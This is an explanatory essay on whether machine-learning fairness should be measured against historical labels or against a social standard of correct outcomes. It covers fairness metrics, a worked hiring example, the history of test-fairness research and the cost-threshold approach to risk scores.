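# Should fairness be measured against historical labels or against a society's notion of correct outcomes?

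## Labels, training and fairness measures

Organisations use machine learning to help decide whom to interview for a job, whom to lend money, whom to detain before trial and whom to enrol in extra medical care. Developers usually train a model on records of past cases to predict the outcome recorded for each person, then test it on more records of the same kind. They check its accuracy and often its fairness, which here means comparing how the model treats groups such as men and women.

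Most fairness measures treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Some define a fair prediction by a society's own standard of correct outcomes, so they hold that a fair model has to depart from the record. Others defend measuring against the record. Still others treat the record as a faulty measurement of an underlying fact, such as who could do the job, and want to judge models against that fact. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how training uses labels and what the fairness measures compute.

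### From records to a model

Suppose an employer keeps a file on past applicants. Each row holds a person's features X, such as test scores and years of experience, and a recorded label Y, which is 1 if the employer hired the person and 0 if not. The row also holds a protected attribute A, which is a group characteristic, such as sex or race, that should make no difference to how the employer treats people. A classifier is a function f that turns features into a prediction, Ŷ = f(X). Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability, and predict 1 when the score passes a threshold.

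Deleting A from the file often fails to hide it. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses browsing history as an example. A visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but many such visits together predict it well, so a model without access to A can make essentially the same predictions as a model with it.

Training is the choice of f. The usual method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), for which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the standard definition. The developer fixes a family F of candidate functions and a loss function, which puts a cost on predicting ŷ when the label is y. ERM then picks the candidate with the smallest average loss over the n people in the file:

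f_ERM = argmin over f in F of (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average is the share of people whose recorded label the model gets wrong. Minimising that share exactly is computationally hard, even for linear rules, so in practice developers minimise a smoother substitute and hope that the errors fall too. If the developer knew the whole population, the best classifier under zero-one loss would predict 1 for features x exactly when more than half of the people with those features have the label 1.

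The loss formula uses the labels as recorded. If the employer turned down a capable woman, a model that also turns her down incurs no loss on her row, and a model that accepts her incurs a loss of 1. Testing on new rows checks whether the model's performance carries over to new people from the same distribution. If the same employer labeled those rows in the same way, the test does not expose the error, and a good result shows only that the model agrees with more of the employer's decisions.

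### What a label records

How much this matters depends on where the label came from. Some labels record a past human decision, such as whether a firm hired someone, how a manager assessed a worker or how a customer rated one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, contrast predicting whom a firm hired with predicting how productive a worker will be, and warn that predicting hiring builds any bias in past hiring into the algorithm. But developers often have little choice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes predicting past human evaluations as a common strategy when the real quantity of interest is missing or prohibitively hard to obtain.

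Other labels are proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know. Arrest is a proxy for crime, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, point out that two people who behave in the same way may face different chances of arrest if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than the other. The cost of a patient's care is a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted cost to find patients with complex health needs. Because of unequal access to care, the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving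 extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

A label can also record an outcome directly, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a student passed an exam. *Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020) treats repayment, like a thermometer reading, as a fact beyond dispute, and distinguishes both from historical human decisions. This is broadly right, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) treats this as a general problem, since many outcomes become visible only after a particular decision. Somebody also has to define the outcome. For example, the US Federal Reserve credit data that Barocas and colleagues analyse record serious delinquency rather than "default" as such. That measure covers being 90 days late on at least one account, a public record item, or a new account with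 a collection agency.

These kinds of label overlap. An arrest is a proxy for an offence, but it is also a police officer's decision. A firm that wants to predict "good employees" has to choose what counts as good, and the choice affects groups differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose poorer employees live far from the city centre and arrive late more often because of traffic. If the firm defines good employees as punctual ones, its label will disadvantage these employees, even if it records arrival times accurately.

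The recorded label is distinct from the true label, which is the fact that the record was meant to capture and which nobody may ever have observed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a target, such as disease burden, and the variable that stands for it in the data. A third kind of label, the fair label, is the outcome a person should have according to a stated social standard. *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020) derives the fair label from the recorded label using a "correction function".

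### Three fairness measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical measures of fairness between groups. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three basic types. The best-known measures, one of each type, are demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Much of their fame comes from the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In the formulas below, a and b are two groups, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

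Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions to each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity requires the employer to select the same share of men as of women. The formula does not include Y, so an auditor can check it without any labels. But the measure does not depend on which men and women the model selects. A company could choose carefully among men and carelessly among women and still pass, as long as it selected both at the same rate.

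Equalized odds compares the groups separately among people with a positive label and among people with a negative one:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first line equates true positive rates, the share of positives the model selects. The second equates false positive rates, the share of negatives it selects by mistake. The label has a moral role here as well as a statistical one, because it sorts people into those with a claim to selection and those without. Barocas and colleagues call the label a stand-in for merit, and accept the criticism that equalizing error rates does no good if the label is inadequate.

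Predictive parity runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the people whom the model selects and requires the same share of them to have a positive label in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Predictive parity compares a model's precision across groups. Like equalized odds, it needs a label, and the result depends on which label the auditor uses. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes this problem in her own analysis of COMPAS. Her data recorded rearrests, while the outcome of interest was reoffending. In the figures she cites, US police had cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people she counted as non-reoffenders had probably reoffended. She concludes that a fairness test on such data may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

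The three measures also conflict. When base rates differ, meaning that one group has a larger share of positive labels, no classifier that selects anybody can satisfy all three. Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the predictions carry no information about the label. Equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold only if the classifier makes no false positives (leaving aside a classifier whose every selection is wrong), which is rare unless prediction is perfect. Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold, but the groups' error rates will then differ, and the two measures become incompatible if negative predictions must also be right equally often in both groups. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove the result for scores under this stricter requirement, showing that any two of the three requirements are incompatible unless the score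 is useless or perfect.

An identity in Chouldechova's paper explains the clash between equalized odds and predictive parity. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, the latter being the share of positives that the classifier misses. Then for any classifier

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless both are zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a score that means the same probability in both groups. At a common threshold of 0.50, the groups have similar precision, 73.1 and 68.5 percent, but false positive rates of 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the group with the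 lower base rate brings its error rates close to the other group's. Those error rates, combined with its lower base rate, imply that its precision falls to about 54 percent.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reaches a parallel result by counting. If a score is calibrated, meaning it matches the actual frequency of positives in each group, then the average score in each group equals that group's base rate p. Suppose that people with negative labels have the same average score u in both groups, and people with positive labels have the same average score v. Then (1 − p)u + pv = p must hold for both groups' values of p. If the base rates differ, the only solution is u = 0 and v = 1, which is perfect prediction.

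### One hiring record and two models

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of each are qualified. The employer hired 50 men and 30 women, all of them qualified, so the hiring record lists 20 qualified women as rejections. Model A copies this record and selects the same 50 men and 30 women. Model B selects all 50 qualified men and all 50 qualified women.

Model A is possible only if the features reveal which qualified women the employer rejected. For example, those 20 women might have had a gap in employment or attended a particular college. If the file contained only sex and qualification, the 50 qualified women would look identical, and a fixed rule would have to select all of them or none.

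An auditor can score either model against the hiring column or the qualification column. Each pair of fractions in the table gives the men's figure first, then the women's.

| | A, scored on hiring | B, scored on hiring | A, scored on qualification | B, scored on qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Selection rate | 50/100, 30/100 | 50/100, 50/100 | 50/100, 30/100 | 50/100, 50/100 |
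| True positive rate | 50/50, 30/30 | 50/50, 30/30 | 50/50, 30/50 | 50/50, 50/50 |
| False positive rate | 0/50, 0/70 | 0/50, 20/70 | 0/50, 0/50 | 0/50, 0/50 |
| Precision | 50/50, 30/30 | 50/50, 30/50 | 50/50, 30/30 | 50/50, 50/50 |

Model A satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity perfectly when measured against the hiring column. Model B looks worse on both. Its false positive rate is zero for men but 20/70, or about 29 percent, for women, and its precision for women is only 30/50. Its only supposed errors are selecting the 20 qualified women whom the employer turned down. Against the qualification column, model B makes no errors, while model A selects every qualified man but only 60 percent of the qualified women.

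Predictive parity does not detect the problem with model A on either column, because everyone A selects is qualified and its errors are all among the people it rejects. Demographic parity uses no label, so A fails it and B passes it whichever column is used.

The choice of column determines whether the measures conflict. In the hiring column, the base rates are 50 and 30 percent, so no useful model can satisfy all three measures. Model A satisfies two only because it predicts that column perfectly. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes this exception for error rates. In the qualification column, both base rates are 50 percent, so the measures don't conflict, and model B satisfies all three.

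A real employer would usually have only the hiring column. With that column as the labels, ERM with zero-one loss would select model A, which makes no errors, over model B, which makes 20. Whether that selection is a mistake depends on which column is the right standard, and neither ERM nor the fairness measures can determine that.

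## The argument that a fair model must depart from the record

Saravanakumar considers a model unfair when the outcomes in its data differ from those society regards as correct. A model that learns this data well will reproduce the difference in future decisions, so a fair model's predictions must differ from some of the recorded labels.

The argument starts from the fact that people don't object to every bias. A model that rates the mood of a text learns that words such as "despair" and "tragedy" go with negative labels, and this makes it useful. A hiring model may similarly learn that being a woman goes with rejection. The two models are statistically alike, since each uses an association in its data to reduce its errors. The hiring model is objectionable because it violates a norm about how employers should treat women, and the records of past applicants don't contain that norm.

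The conflict between the fairness measures gives Saravanakumar a further reason to look outside the data. The owner of a model that fails one measure can often point to another that it passes, and the measures provide no way to decide which matters more. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. It does not help much either, because the model could not use any feature that the protected attribute affects, and sex or race may affect nearly every feature.

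### From recorded labels to fair labels

Saravanakumar puts the contrast in two formulas:

f_ERM = argmin over f of P(Y ≠ Ŷ)

f_fair = argmin over f of P(Y_fair ≠ Ŷ), where Y_fair = f_c(Y)

The formula for f_ERM is ERM with zero-one loss, written as a probability. The formula for f_fair is the same except that it replaces the recorded label with the fair label, which the correction function f_c computes from the recorded one. In the hiring example, a suitable correction would relabel the 20 qualified women whom the employer rejected, and training on the corrected labels would then favour model B over model A.

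Whether fairness seems to reduce accuracy depends on which labels the model is measured against. On the hiring column, model B seems to lose ten points of accuracy by being fair, but on the corrected labels, model A falls ten points short. If the employer's decisions were unfair, disagreeing with some of them is no loss. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it does not depend on how Saravanakumar would correct the labels, which is a weaker part.

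The correction function cannot produce the intended correction as the formula is written. It depends only on the label, and with two possible labels only four such functions exist: keep every label, swap them all, make them all 1 or make them all 0. The employer rejected 50 men and 70 women, and all 120 have the label 0, so any function of the label treats them identically. Saravanakumar writes in the surrounding text that the correction depends on the protected attribute, so the formula should read f_c(Y, A). Even that version cannot distinguish the 20 qualified women from the other 50 women the employer rejected. It would need more information about each woman or have to pick among them at random.

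### The gate variable

Saravanakumar's scheme picks at random. It gives each person a gate, C, which is either open (1) or shut (0). An open gate lets the recorded label through to the prediction. A shut gate blocks it, and a separate rule that depends only on the person's group supplies the prediction:

Ŷ = g_classifier(Y) if C = 1

Ŷ = g_fairness(A) if C = 0

The gate is open or closed depending on the person's group and a random draw, U_C. The developer sets the probability of that draw according to how unfair the data are and how far the model should depart from them. The gate should block the record mainly for the disadvantaged group.

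Saravanakumar compares this to the epsilon-greedy strategy in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. An epsilon-greedy program usually takes the action with the best estimated results, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. The gate also mixes a learned rule with deliberate departures from it. But an epsilon-greedy program departs from its best estimate to learn about actions it has seldom tried, whereas Saravanakumar wants the departures for their own sake. An employer using the gate might still learn something, because some women it would otherwise have rejected could show how well they work.

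In the hiring example, suppose every man's gate stays open, each woman's gate shuts with probability 2/7, and the fairness rule accepts every woman whose gate is shut. The 30 women whom the employer hired are selected either way. Of the 70 whom it rejected, 20 are now selected on average, so the model selects 50 women and 50 men, as model B does. But the gate shuts at random, regardless of qualification, so on average only about 6 of those 20 women are qualified. Most of the women whom the employer wrongly rejected stay rejected.

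The gate's equation also needs correcting before anyone could use it. Saravanakumar writes it as A ⊕ U_C, where ⊕ normally means "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If U_C equals 1 with probability q, the gate is open with probability q in the group coded 0 and with probability 1 − q in the group coded 1. Keeping the men's gates always open would therefore keep the women's always shut, making the setting in the example impossible. Using a separate probability for each group solves this.

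A harder problem is that the gate takes the recorded label Y as input, and a new applicant has no label yet because the employer wants the model's help in deciding. One remedy is to train an ordinary model first and pass its prediction through the gate in place of Y. Using model A as the ordinary model gives the results above.

The other remedy is to apply the gate to the training file and then train on the corrected labels, which is closer to what Saravanakumar describes as correcting the dataset. This can fail without anyone noticing. In the hiring example, the features reveal which women the employer rejected. After the correction, about 2/7 of the women with those features have the label 1. Because this is less than half, the best classifier under zero-one loss still rejects all 70 women. If the developer raises the probability above one half, the classifier accepts all 70.

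### What the scheme implies for the fairness measures

Saravanakumar swaps the formulas for equalized odds and predictive parity. The paper defines equalized odds as Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, which means that among people with the same prediction, the recorded label does not depend on group. That is predictive parity, in the strict form that also covers negative predictions. The paper defines predictive parity as Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which is equalized odds. The error matters little because the later discussion of the gate uses both names in the usual way.

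Saravanakumar argues that with the gate in place, a person's group can affect the prediction only by opening or shutting the gate. The scheme therefore satisfies a looser version of demographic parity, which ignores any influence that runs through the gate, and a similarly loosened version of equalized odds among people with the same recorded label. The developer can trade one measure against the other by changing how often the gate shuts. This claim is right at the extremes. If every gate is open, the prediction depends only on the recorded label, so equalized odds holds on the record. Demographic parity holds if every gate is shut and the fairness rule gives everybody the same answer.

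The loosened versions guarantee very little between the extremes, because they compare people whose gates are in the same state, while an auditor compares whole groups. In the hiring example, they would still hold if the women's gates shut with probability 1/7, although the model would then select 40 women and 50 men. They can also fail, because the fairness rule's only input is the person's group. If gates shut in both groups and the rule treats the groups differently, predictions behind shut gates depend on group.

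Predictive parity is the measure that Saravanakumar thinks a fair model should violate. The correction overrides the record mainly for the disadvantaged group, so predictions for that group should agree with the record less often:

P(Y = v | Ŷ = v, A = advantaged) > P(Y = v | Ŷ = v, A = disadvantaged)

Saravanakumar states this for both positive (v = 1) and negative (v = 0) predictions, but Model B shows that it works only for positive ones. The inequality holds for v = 1 because B's precision on the hiring column is 100 percent for men and 60 percent for women. It fails for v = 0 because the employer rejected everyone whom B rejects, so the figure is 100 percent for both groups.

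Any correction that only turns women's rejections into acceptances has this result, because the employer also rejected every woman the model still rejects. To satisfy the inequality for negative predictions, a model would have to reject some women the employer hired, and nobody trying to undo discrimination against women would want that.

The point is sound for positive predictions, and it matters for audits. A model that makes up for past discrimination will look less precise for the disadvantaged group when the auditor scores it on the record. A model that selects badly from that group will also look less precise, and the auditor cannot tell the two apart from the record alone. However, model B has the same precision for men and women when it is scored on the qualification column. Saravanakumar's objection therefore applies to predictive parity measured against unfair labels, and gives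 no reason to reject the measure once the labels are fair.

### How test researchers met the same problem

Psychologists had debated much of this half a century earlier. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money, and critics soon asked whether admission and employment tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed, most of it from 1966 to 1976. Testing researchers used the term "criterion" for the outcome a test is supposed to predict, such as a student's later grades or a supervisor's rating. The criterion has the same role as the recorded label in machine learning.

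Anne Cleary proposed the first formal definition of test bias in *Test Bias* (1966). By her definition, a test is biased against or in favour of a group if predictions based on it are consistently too low or too high for that group's members. She compared Black and white students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) with their college grades at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups in how scores related to grades. At the southwestern college, the scores predicted better grades for Black students than they earned, which by her definition was a slight bias in their favour.

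This method assumes the grades are correct. Later, larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT might still be biased, just less than the grades. A study that uses grades as the standard cannot rule this out.

Robert Thorndike complained in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed the criterion was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". He also argued that researchers should judge how an institution uses a test rather than the scores themselves. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, concluded from this that an institution could use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly.

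Thorndike proposed that an institution should select from each group in proportion to the share of that group who would succeed. If half of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. Nancy Cole then proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Her rule amounts to equal true positive rates, and machine learning researchers reintroduced it in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". But both rules define success by the criterion, so neither resolves Thorndike's complaint. If supervisors underrate one group, its members will count as failures under either rule.

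Richard Darlington, also writing in 1971, compared the competing definitions by restating them as correlations. Write r(A, R) for the correlation between group and test score, r(A, Y) for that between group and criterion, and r(R, Y) for that between test score and criterion. A fair test would then have to satisfy one of these equations:

- r(A, R) = r(A, Y) / r(R, Y), which corresponds to Cleary's definition
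- r(A, R) = r(A, Y), which corresponds to Thorndike's
- r(A, R) = r(A, Y) × r(R, Y), which means that group has no effect on the score beyond its link with the criterion
- r(A, R) = 0, which corresponds to demographic parity

If group membership correlates with the criterion at 0.2 and the test correlates with it at 0.5, the permitted correlation between group membership and test score is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the definition of fairness. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on the criterion. His proof anticipated the incompatibility results of 2016.

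### Darlington's adjusted criterion

Darlington proposed that people stop arguing about "cultural fairness" and speak instead of "cultural optimality", which separates two questions. The first is how an institution should balance performance on the criterion against its interest in selecting members of a particular group. Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, quotes Darlington as calling this a "subjective, policy-level question". The second, which is empirical, is how well a test predicts the outcome the institution wants once it has decided on that balance.

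The institution answers the policy question with a number, k, and then selects the applicants with the highest predicted values of

Y − kC

Here C codes the applicant's group, with 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, so the formula subtracts k from the majority's scores. This C is unrelated to Saravanakumar's gate. If the criterion is a grade average and k is 0.5, a majority applicant with a predicted average of 3.2 has an adjusted figure of 2.7 and ranks below a minority applicant with a predicted average of 2.9. A majority applicant with 3.5 would still rank above both.

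In *Bias in Selection*, Cole worked out the effect on a whole pool of applicants. In one of her examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts the criterion equally well for both groups, but the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower on the criterion. The table gives the results of four rules. The last column gives the value of k that would produce the same cutoffs, given that one point on the test predicts half a point on the criterion.

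| Rule | Test cutoff, minority | Test cutoff, majority | Minority selected | Majority selected | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted criterion (Cleary) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0 |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | about 0.3 |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | about 0.4 |
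| Darlington with k = 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |

In this example, each rule has the same effect as some choice of k, so an institution that adopts Thorndike's or Cole's rule gives extra weight to minority applicants whether or not it says so. Demographic parity holds at k = 0.5 because the groups' averages on the criterion differ by 0.5.

In the example, raising k also lowers the chance of success of the last minority applicant selected. With k at zero, the last applicant selected from either group has a 66 percent chance of success. With k at 0.5, the chance is about 46 percent for the last minority applicant selected and about 69 percent for the last majority applicant. Cole objected that Darlington's model puts other considerations above the criterion and may lead an institution to overlook the harm of selecting many people who then fail. But she also found that the overall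 success rate of the people selected differed little between rules. In her five cases, the largest fall between an employer-friendly rule and her own was from 88 to 81 percent.

Another of her cases shows why Darlington's version is cleaner than a correction function. Minority applicants do half a point better on the criterion than majority applicants with the same test score, so using the score without regard to group underrates them. With k at 0.5, the adjusted prediction is 0.5 + 0.5X − 1.0C, where X is the test score. Half of the deduction from majority applicants corrects the test's error, and the other half is the institution's preference. Correcting the error alone would select 20 percent of each group. Adding the preference would select 46 percent of minority applicants and 13.6 percent of majority applicants. Because the formula separates the two, someone can accept the correction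 and reject the preference. Saravanakumar's gate uses one probability for both how unfair the data are and how far to depart from them, so it doesn't separate the correction from the preference.

Naming the favoured group openly has another advantage. Su reports that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick analysed cases where the minority applicants are Japanese or Chinese Americans and the majority are white. In these cases, Thorndike's and Cole's rules set the lower cutoff for the white applicants, which makes selection harder for the minority. Under Darlington's criterion, the institution chooses which group k favours.

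Su goes further and asks the institution to put a value on each possible result, such as accepting a minority applicant who would fail or rejecting a majority applicant who would succeed. The institution then calculates the cutoffs from those values. People who disagree with the values will call the result unfair, and Su concludes that no universal procedure for fair selection can exist.

### A standard from outside the data

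Saravanakumar says that many papers describe fairness as a sociological issue rather than a statistical one. Darlington's division of the question makes this distinction precise. Two colleges could have identical records of applicants, tests and grades, agree on every calculation, and still choose different values of k. More data would improve their predictions of Y but would not bring them closer to agreeing on k. The standard of fairness comes from outside the data, although an institution needs data to apply it.

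On this view, a fair model may depart from a record that contains no mistakes. The grades in Cole's example could be perfectly accurate, and a college could still set k at 0.5. The view therefore differs from the claim that the record is wrong. It also differs from the claim that fairness belongs to institutions rather than to models, since Saravanakumar and Darlington both build the social standard into the selection rule.

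The same data can be used to argue that a test is too generous to a group and that it is too harsh on it. At the end of the 1980s, a committee reviewed the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US government employment offices used to refer people to jobs. The committee's chapter in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* includes test results and supervisors' ratings for 91 white and 45 Black carpenters. Among those who passed the test, 13 percent of the white carpenters and 38 percent of the Black carpenters did poor work, so by that measure the test was too generous to Black carpenters. But among those who did good work, 15 percent of the white carpenters and 50 percent of the Black carpenters had failed the test, so by that measure it was too harsh on Black carpenters.

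The committee noted that these figures depend on the supervisors' ratings being valid, repeating Thorndike's point. It decided between the two charges by making a value judgment that the test's shortcomings should not weigh more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination. It therefore recommended keeping some form of score adjustment.

The employment offices already adjusted test scores by group. They reported each applicant's percentile within his or her own racial or ethnic group, so for one family of jobs a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a score of 70. This resembles subtracting k from the majority's scores, except that the gap between the groups' test scores determined the size of the adjustment and nobody chose it. Employers saw only the percentiles, and the committee warned that they might assume that people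 with the same percentile had the same raw score. Hutchinson and Mitchell record that the agency introduced the practice in 1981 without public debate. It became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991. An openly stated k would have been just as easy to oppose, but opponents would have known what the adjustment was.

Some recent work again calculates the correction from the record. Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, want predictions to compensate for past disparities. For two groups a and b, they require

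P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) + P(Y = 1 | A = b)

In the hiring example the record favours men by 20 percentage points, so the model would now have to go well beyond model B and favour women by 20 points, for instance by selecting 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men.

To train such a model, the researchers added to the usual loss a penalty for violating the equation, weighted by β. They tested the method on COMPAS data and on the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute in both. At every value of β, it reduced the combined past and predicted disparity more than a demographic parity penalty did, as expected, since it was the only method trained to reduce that quantity. The loss of accuracy against the recorded labels was statistically significant from β = 0.2 upwards on the Adult data,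 and only from 0.6 on COMPAS.

The COMPAS test shows a problem with the equation, which treats every gap in the record as an injustice to be compensated for. Men generally reoffend more often than women. If they did so in these data, the equation would require the model to predict reoffending more often for women than for men, and few people would call that compensation for an injustice. To exclude such cases, a developer has to decide which gaps are unjust, and cannot do so from the size of a gap.

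## The case for measuring against recorded outcomes

Some gaps between groups reflect facts that a decision ought to take into account. If a disease is more common in one group, a clinic that treats the sick will treat more people from that group. Defenders of using recorded outcomes argue that a model should predict such facts as well as it can, and that auditors should judge it against what happened. They disagree among themselves about whether error rates should also be equal between groups.

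### Equal opportunity and the recorded outcome

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which is Cole's rule of equal true positive rates. For a lender, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace demographic parity. The measure allows a lender to choose carelessly in one group, which it may do because it has little data on that group. The measure also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in the outcome. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues write that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

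Equalized odds allows predictions to differ between groups to the extent that the outcome does. If the outcome measures merit or need, differences in merit or need can justify different selection rates. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, apply this to software that predicts which students need help to graduate. A correct prediction is best for every student, since those who are doing well don't need the help. If a larger share of minority students is at risk, a useful model with equal error rates will offer help to a larger share of them, which demographic parity would forbid.

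This reasoning assumes that the data closely match the underlying facts, an assumption known in the literature as "what you see is what you get". Dunkelau and Duong adopt this assumption even though they accept that grading can be biased. They argue that earlier grades, fair or not, feed into the final average that determines whether a student qualifies for a master's programme. That is a good reason to use grades to predict who will qualify, but it doesn't show that the students who miss out are less able.

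Hardt and colleagues' defence of perfect prediction has a similar difficulty. It works for loan repayment, but their examples of favourable outcomes also include college admission and promotion. It doesn't work for promotion, because a perfect predictor of past promotions would copy any bias the managers had.

Hardt and colleagues tested the measures on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months, and the hypothetical lender profited from lending to people with at least an 82 percent chance of avoiding this. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder to qualify than others. Equal opportunity earned 92.8 percent of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8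 percent. They add that equal opportunity puts the burden of poor predictions on the lender, which can improve them, whereas rejected applicants cannot.

### One threshold for everyone

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also relies on outcomes but rejects equal error rates as a goal. It recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating equal risks equally, with a threshold based on costs and benefits. Suppose detaining a defendant costs society c, preventing a crime is worth b, and the defendant would commit a crime with probability r if released. Detention is then worthwhile when r × b exceeds c, or when r exceeds c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50 percent for every defendant.

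A decision maker who follows this rule will usually make errors at different rates in different groups, even if every risk estimate is right. Suppose a clinic offers an invasive test to patients with more than a 50 percent risk of a disease. Every patient's risk is either 60 or 20 percent, and the clinic knows which. Of the 100 patients in each group, 50 in group a and 20 in group b have the higher risk.

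| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 50 | 20 |
| Patients who are ill | 40 | 28 |
| Patients who are healthy | 60 | 72 |
| Healthy patients tested | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The clinic treats patients with the same risk alike, yet a healthy patient in group a is three times as likely to be tested as one in group b. The clinic could equalize the false positive rates by also testing 20 low-risk patients from group b. About 16 of them would be healthy, which would raise the group's rate to 24/72, or 33 percent. But the clinic would then be giving those 20 people an invasive test at a level of risk at which it tests nobody in group a. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because error rates include people far from the threshold, while a double standard shows up in how the clinic treats people close to it.

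The researchers found the same pattern when they estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in survey data on about 15,000 US adults. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans had diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent would cover 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of each group, a health service would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because the service would miss some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and test some white Americans with little to gain.

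Removing race from the model does similar damage. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a nominal risk threshold of 1.5 percent corresponds to an actual risk of about 3 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. Treating people with equal risk equally can therefore require the model to use race.

It also requires the model to use other relevant information, because accurate outcomes and matching default rates do not rule out discrimination. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, and if Black and white residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, a given score would correspond to the same default rate in both groups. But if Black applicants mostly lived in postcodes with high default rates, the bank could turn down nearly all of them, including many it would have approved had it looked at their incomes.

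The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* disputes that equal error rates encourage better data. In records from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. A risk model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, scoring 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. The researchers could equalize the rates by worsening the model's predictions for Black defendants until its score for that group fell to 0.57. A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of poor data, and a developer can close it without helping anyone.

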